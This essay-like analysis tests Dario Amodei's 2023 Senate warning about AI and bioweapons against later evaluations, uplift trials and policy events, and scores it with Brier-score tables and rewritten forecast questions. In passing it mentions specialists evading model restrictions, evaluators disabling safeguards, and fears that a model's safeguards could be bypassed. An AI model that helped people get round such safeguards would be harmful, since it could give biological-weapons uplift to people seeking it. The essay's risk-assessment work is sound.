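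Amodei had warned that AI would give many more people the ability to attack. The five cases involved working scientists, several with state support, who had skills and in some cases laboratories before they used Claude. A model that speeds up their work may make them more dangerous, but it doesn't increase the number of people capable of an attack. The cases are better evidence that specialists want these models and will evade restrictions to use them. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

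The cases also don't rule out attempts by novices. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, so they aren't a representative sample, and the company can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. It reported no attack in any of the five cases and said it did not take them as evidence that a biological threat aided by Claude was imminent. As of early December 2026, no AI-assisted biological attack seems to be publicly known.

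## Whether the forecast came true and how to score it

Hardly anyone seems to have published a comparison of Amodei's exact wording with the evidence. Amodei has defended the forecast in general terms, and several people have given views on the wider danger.

### What Amodei and others have said since

Amodei returned to the forecast in November 2024, sixteen months after the hearing. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls telling the Senate that serious biological risks might come within two to three years, and adds that "things have proceeded apace". He also says the risks were "not here today". The models of the time sometimes gave information that a search engine didn't, but he says nobody could combine it into something dangerous from start to finish. By his own account, then, the forecast had not yet come true eight months before the two-year mark.

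His prediction about ASL-3 is easier to check. He said he would "not be surprised at all" if Anthropic reached it in 2025, and would be very surprised if it took until 2030. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections as a precaution in May 2025, so he was right about when his company would act, though not necessarily about when models would gain the ability.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defended the 2023 warning but did not revisit the years he had named. Sceptics had said in 2023 that everything necessary was on Google. He replied that this was never true, and that by the end of that year models were clearly providing more than Google for some steps. He said the sceptics then "retreated" to the objection that models couldn't help with the whole process. In response, he cited Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models were "perhaps doubling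 or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thought models were "likely now approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in engineering or a science other than biology through the whole process.

He wrote this halfway through the narrower window, and "approaching the point" is still short of what he had forecast. "Likelihood of success" is also a stronger claim than the published evidence supports. The large gain in the Claude Opus 4 planning trial was in scores for written plans, and a tripling is outside the range that Hong and colleagues estimated to be plausible for laboratory work.

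A commenter on an online forum asked in 2026 whether Amodei's 2023 claim was now "outdated" or "partially supported", and leaned towards outdated. The commenter said Amodei had called the risk "emerging and theoretical" in July 2023, but that phrase is in neither his written testimony nor the transcript that Hendrix published. The nearest wording is his written remark that the systems of 2023 were "showing the first, nascent signs of risk". The misattributed phrase turns his warning that the danger would grow into a reassurance that it was small. "Outdated" fairly describes his account of the 2023 models, but he expected later models to be more dangerous.

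Other people have judged the danger without judging the forecast. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, a sceptical newsletter article, cited the testimony while it was still recent and counted biological weapons among the "speculative risks" of AI, but it came far too early to show whether the forecast was right. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reported that Moreno was objecting to talk of human extinction from a company about to sell shares to the public. His complaint was about Amodei's tone in general and doesn't bear on whether Amodei was right about biology.

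Raj Panjabi, the White House's top biosecurity official under President Biden, comes closer to a verdict. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) discussed Bill Gates's warning that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including the ability to mount a biological attack. Panjabi agreed that AI had crossed a line in design. But people still need synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and he wrote that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers".

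### Judging the five parts

The part of Amodei's forecast about AI's capability has held up best. Ho and Berg showed for Epoch AI that models were below human experts on most public multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023 and now clearly exceed them. On practical virology questions, the best models of 2026 score more than twice as high as specialists. But Amodei forecast that AI would fill in *all* the missing pieces, and the gaps in the Claude Mythos 5 plans count against that. The evidence better fits a forecast that AI would fill in most of the missing pieces of written knowledge.

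The evidence is much weaker on who gains the ability. AI has most clearly helped trained scientists, who were already closest to having it, and the one large laboratory trial of beginners found little or no benefit. Amodei's essay describes the group he has in mind more precisely than his testimony did, as people with a technical degree in another subject. If he had told the senators this in 2023, somebody could have recruited such people and tested them. Nobody seems to have published a large trial on them, so this part of the forecast remains unproven.

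He also got the date roughly right, if something like the forecast capability has arrived. Test scores rose steeply in 2025 and 2026, the years he named. In June 2026, with a month of the narrower window left, Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical background. He had also said there was "some chance of 2024", implying that the capability probably wouldn't arrive that year, and it didn't.

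The guardrails condition is harder to judge. Amodei wrote about what would happen without appropriate guardrails, and his company and some others then put them in place. A bet on the forecast that held only in a world without guardrails would now be called off, with neither side winning. That leaves a counterfactual claim about what AI would have done for attackers if the companies had released it unprotected.

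Researchers can test half of that claim. They can switch off a model's safeguards and measure what it knows and how much it helps volunteers, as Anthropic, SecureBio and Hong and colleagues all did. They can't find out how many more people would have become capable of an attack if every model had been unprotected. Open-weight models come closest to that situation, but there is little public evidence on their biological skill. The word "appropriate" is also open to interpretation. A critic could argue that the gap in Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms meant the condition was partly met all along. The condition could also be met more fully later. Amodei wrote in his essay that the filters account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and that no company is obliged to keep them.

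The last part of the forecast is its probability, which can't be scored. Amodei told the senators that the risk was "substantial" but didn't specify how likely that was.

### What the missing probability costs

A reasonable person could take "substantial risk" to mean a 20 percent chance or a 70 percent chance. If it means 20 percent, we would expect four out of five such warnings not to come true, so a single miss hardly counts against the forecaster.

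The forecast's *Brier score* depends heavily on how the forecast is read. The score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The middle row uses "50-50", which Amodei said the risk could be when he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast two weeks after the hearing.

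| "Substantial risk" read as | Score if the forecast came true | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70 percent | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Amodei gave no probability, so anyone who assigns one afterwards can make his forecast score well or badly. A defender can read it as 70 percent if the forecast came true and 20 percent if it didn't, which keeps his Brier score at 0.09 or below (lower is better). A critic can do the reverse and keep it at 0.49 or above. A number given in advance would have prevented both. It would also have given him a reason to be candid, because forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying so, and 0.41 by saying 70 percent to get attention.

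Even if the forecast had a number attached, a few quiet years would show very little about the danger of an actual attack. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* summarises a survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.3 percent without the AI capabilities in question and 1.5 percent with them, and thought that safeguards could bring it back nearly to the lower figure. The chance of two years with no epidemic is about 97 percent if the higher figure is right and about 99.4 percent if AI makes no difference, so two quiet years should barely change anyone's mind. It would take about 57 quiet years to halve the odds that the higher figure is right.

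Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that biological attacks are extremely rare, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. The deadliest attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. In his essay, Amodei called the gap between what models can do and what violent people choose to do the best objection to his view. He wrote that he would bet against attacks beginning as soon as they became widely possible.

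### Forecasts that are easier to check

Amodei has made at least one claim that a critic could score. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt checked this a little over seven months later in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He read the claim generously, as applying only to Anthropic, and counted mainly the code that employees merge into the company's shared software. He estimated that AI was writing about half of this code, although a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Greenblatt took the range of three to six months to suggest that Amodei saw an even chance of reaching 90 percent by about four and a half months, and so roughly a 65 percent chance by the end of six. A miss at 65 percent has a Brier score of 0.42.

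That claim was right about the direction but wrong about the date. Eighteen months after he made it, Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI "writes most of the code at Anthropic". A forecast that is wrong at its deadline can look right a year later, which is a good reason to write the deadline down. Greenblatt was more troubled by what Amodei said after the deadline. Amodei had said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and he added that this held "on many teams" only when the interviewer pressed him. Greenblatt concluded that people should trust precise claims in Anthropic's official documents more than Amodei's passing remarks. This matters for the biological forecast too, since Amodei has mostly reviewed it in interviews and essays.

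In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI companies automating their whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. He was speaking to a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, who had questioned Amodei three years earlier. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so it can't do very well or very badly. It is still more useful to lawmakers than "substantial risk", because they can use it to judge how seriously to prepare and can compare it with other people's numbers. But Kokotajlo's short statement didn't define when the research process would count as automated, and people may well argue about that in 2028.

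Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have bet on a version of Amodei's forecast. The question, *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, quotes his testimony and has a deadline at the end of 2026. In October 2025 the price implied a 64 percent chance of a yes. The question covers whether AI could produce a plan, but not whether more people could carry one out. The market had about 20 traders, so the price is only a rough guide to what informed people thought.

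Traders in another Manifold market, *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), put the chance of such a system at 57 percent by the start of 2026 and 75 percent by the start of 2027. Only four people had traded, and the question also covers cyber attacks, so a model that only turned beginners into good hackers would count. *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access to*, a market on pandemic agents, has the best rule. It relies on a study like those of OpenAI and RAND, and "access" means a theoretical plan that biologists judge workable. The question can therefore be settled without an attack, although traders could still disagree about how much easier access must be to count as "far easier access".

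### The forecast rewritten

Amodei could have given the senators something like the following three questions. The probabilities are only illustrations, since he never gave any.

| Question | Deadline | Probability | Resolves yes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 25 July 2026 | 70 percent | An outside evaluator finds that a model without guardrails beats the average specialist on practical virology questions whose answers are not online |
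| Planning | 31 December 2026 | 40 percent | In a randomised trial of at least 100 science graduates with no biology training, those with such a model are at least twice as likely as those with only the internet to write a plan that experts judge workable |
| Laboratory skill | 31 December 2026 | 20 percent | In a randomised trial of at least 150 beginners, those with such a model are at least twice as likely to complete harmless stand-in tasks, by a margin too large to put down to chance |

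All three questions specify a model without guardrails, which keeps Amodei's condition and makes it testable. The knowledge question would have resolved yes by June 2026, when SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its content filters off. The planning question has no answer because no published trial meets its terms. Anthropic's 2025 trial is the nearest, but outsiders can't check its grading. Using Anthropic's threshold wouldn't have helped, because *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* notes that it is unclear where the company got its thresholds. A forecaster who depends on somebody running a study therefore needs a rule for what happens if nobody does, and calling the question void is fairer than counting it as a no.

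The question about laboratory skill is on track to be scored "no" based on Hong and colleagues' trial, but that trial was too small to show much. If the scoring rules had required a trial with a good chance of detecting a real effect, this one wouldn't have qualified and the question would still be open. Someone would have had to decide in 2023 whether to include that requirement, before knowing which side it would favour.

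### Reasons to stay vague

Amodei had some good reasons not to be this precise, but secrecy is a weak one. It justifies withholding the details of Anthropic's tests, but an attacker would learn nothing from a probability or from knowing whether the forecast is about biologists or the general public.

His audience is a better excuse for not giving a probability. A senator who hears "20 percent" may take it to mean that nothing will happen, and news reports already had trouble with "two to three years". Greenblatt found that people often misreport Amodei's predictions even when he hedges them carefully. Giving a number can also make a speaker seem to know more than he does. In his 2026 essay Amodei wrote that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", which may be an honest description of how little anyone knows. But he wanted Congress to act, and he could have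 given a range. Legislators have to weigh the danger against the drawbacks of slowing an industry, and for that they need some idea of how likely it is.

The strongest reason not to score Amodei on accuracy alone is that he was trying to prevent what he described. If a warning works, the danger never appears and the person who gave it looks wrong. In September 2026 he was still presenting biological terrorism as something to prevent, when he asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI*). The Forecasting Research Institute's survey avoids this problem by asking for one probability with safeguards and another without. Amodei's written testimony described only the world without guardrails.

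Harsh scoring can also discourage people from forecasting at all. Greenblatt worried that his own article would do this, and promised to make an extra effort to praise chief executives who make specific short-term predictions. Amodei similarly told Fridman that it is "dangerous to cry wolf", because people who are told a model is risky and then see that it is harmless will stop listening. His answer was a rule that commits a company to stronger protections once a model passes a certain test.

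### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Panjabi wants governments to adopt rules like this. He gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because officials had already agreed that sustained person-to-person spread would be the signal to act, and hospital data from the area showed no unexpected rise in cases. Agreeing on the signal beforehand guarded against both missing an emergency and raising a false alarm.

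He proposes three triggers for AI and biology. The first is evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. The second is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The third is an order to a DNA supplier or automated laboratory for a dangerous sequence that an AI system designed. A model merely answering a dangerous question would not set off any of them. The triggers emphasize what people can do with a model's help, which is where the evidence on Amodei's forecast is thinnest.

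Lawmakers could act on such triggers without first agreeing on how likely they are or what "substantial" means. The lack of an agreed procedure has already caused trouble. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how officials improvised in 2026 when they feared that people could bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions.

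A weakness of Panjabi's plan is that most of the actions he pairs with the triggers have to be taken before the triggers are met. He wants independent experts to test models before release, developers to make AI-designed sequences traceable, and DNA suppliers and automated laboratories to screen more of their orders. Without the testing and tracing, probably nobody would notice that a trigger had been met. Under the voluntary accord they signed with the White House in October 2026, companies still decide for themselves how much outside testing to allow, and a Senate bill on screening has not advanced since January.
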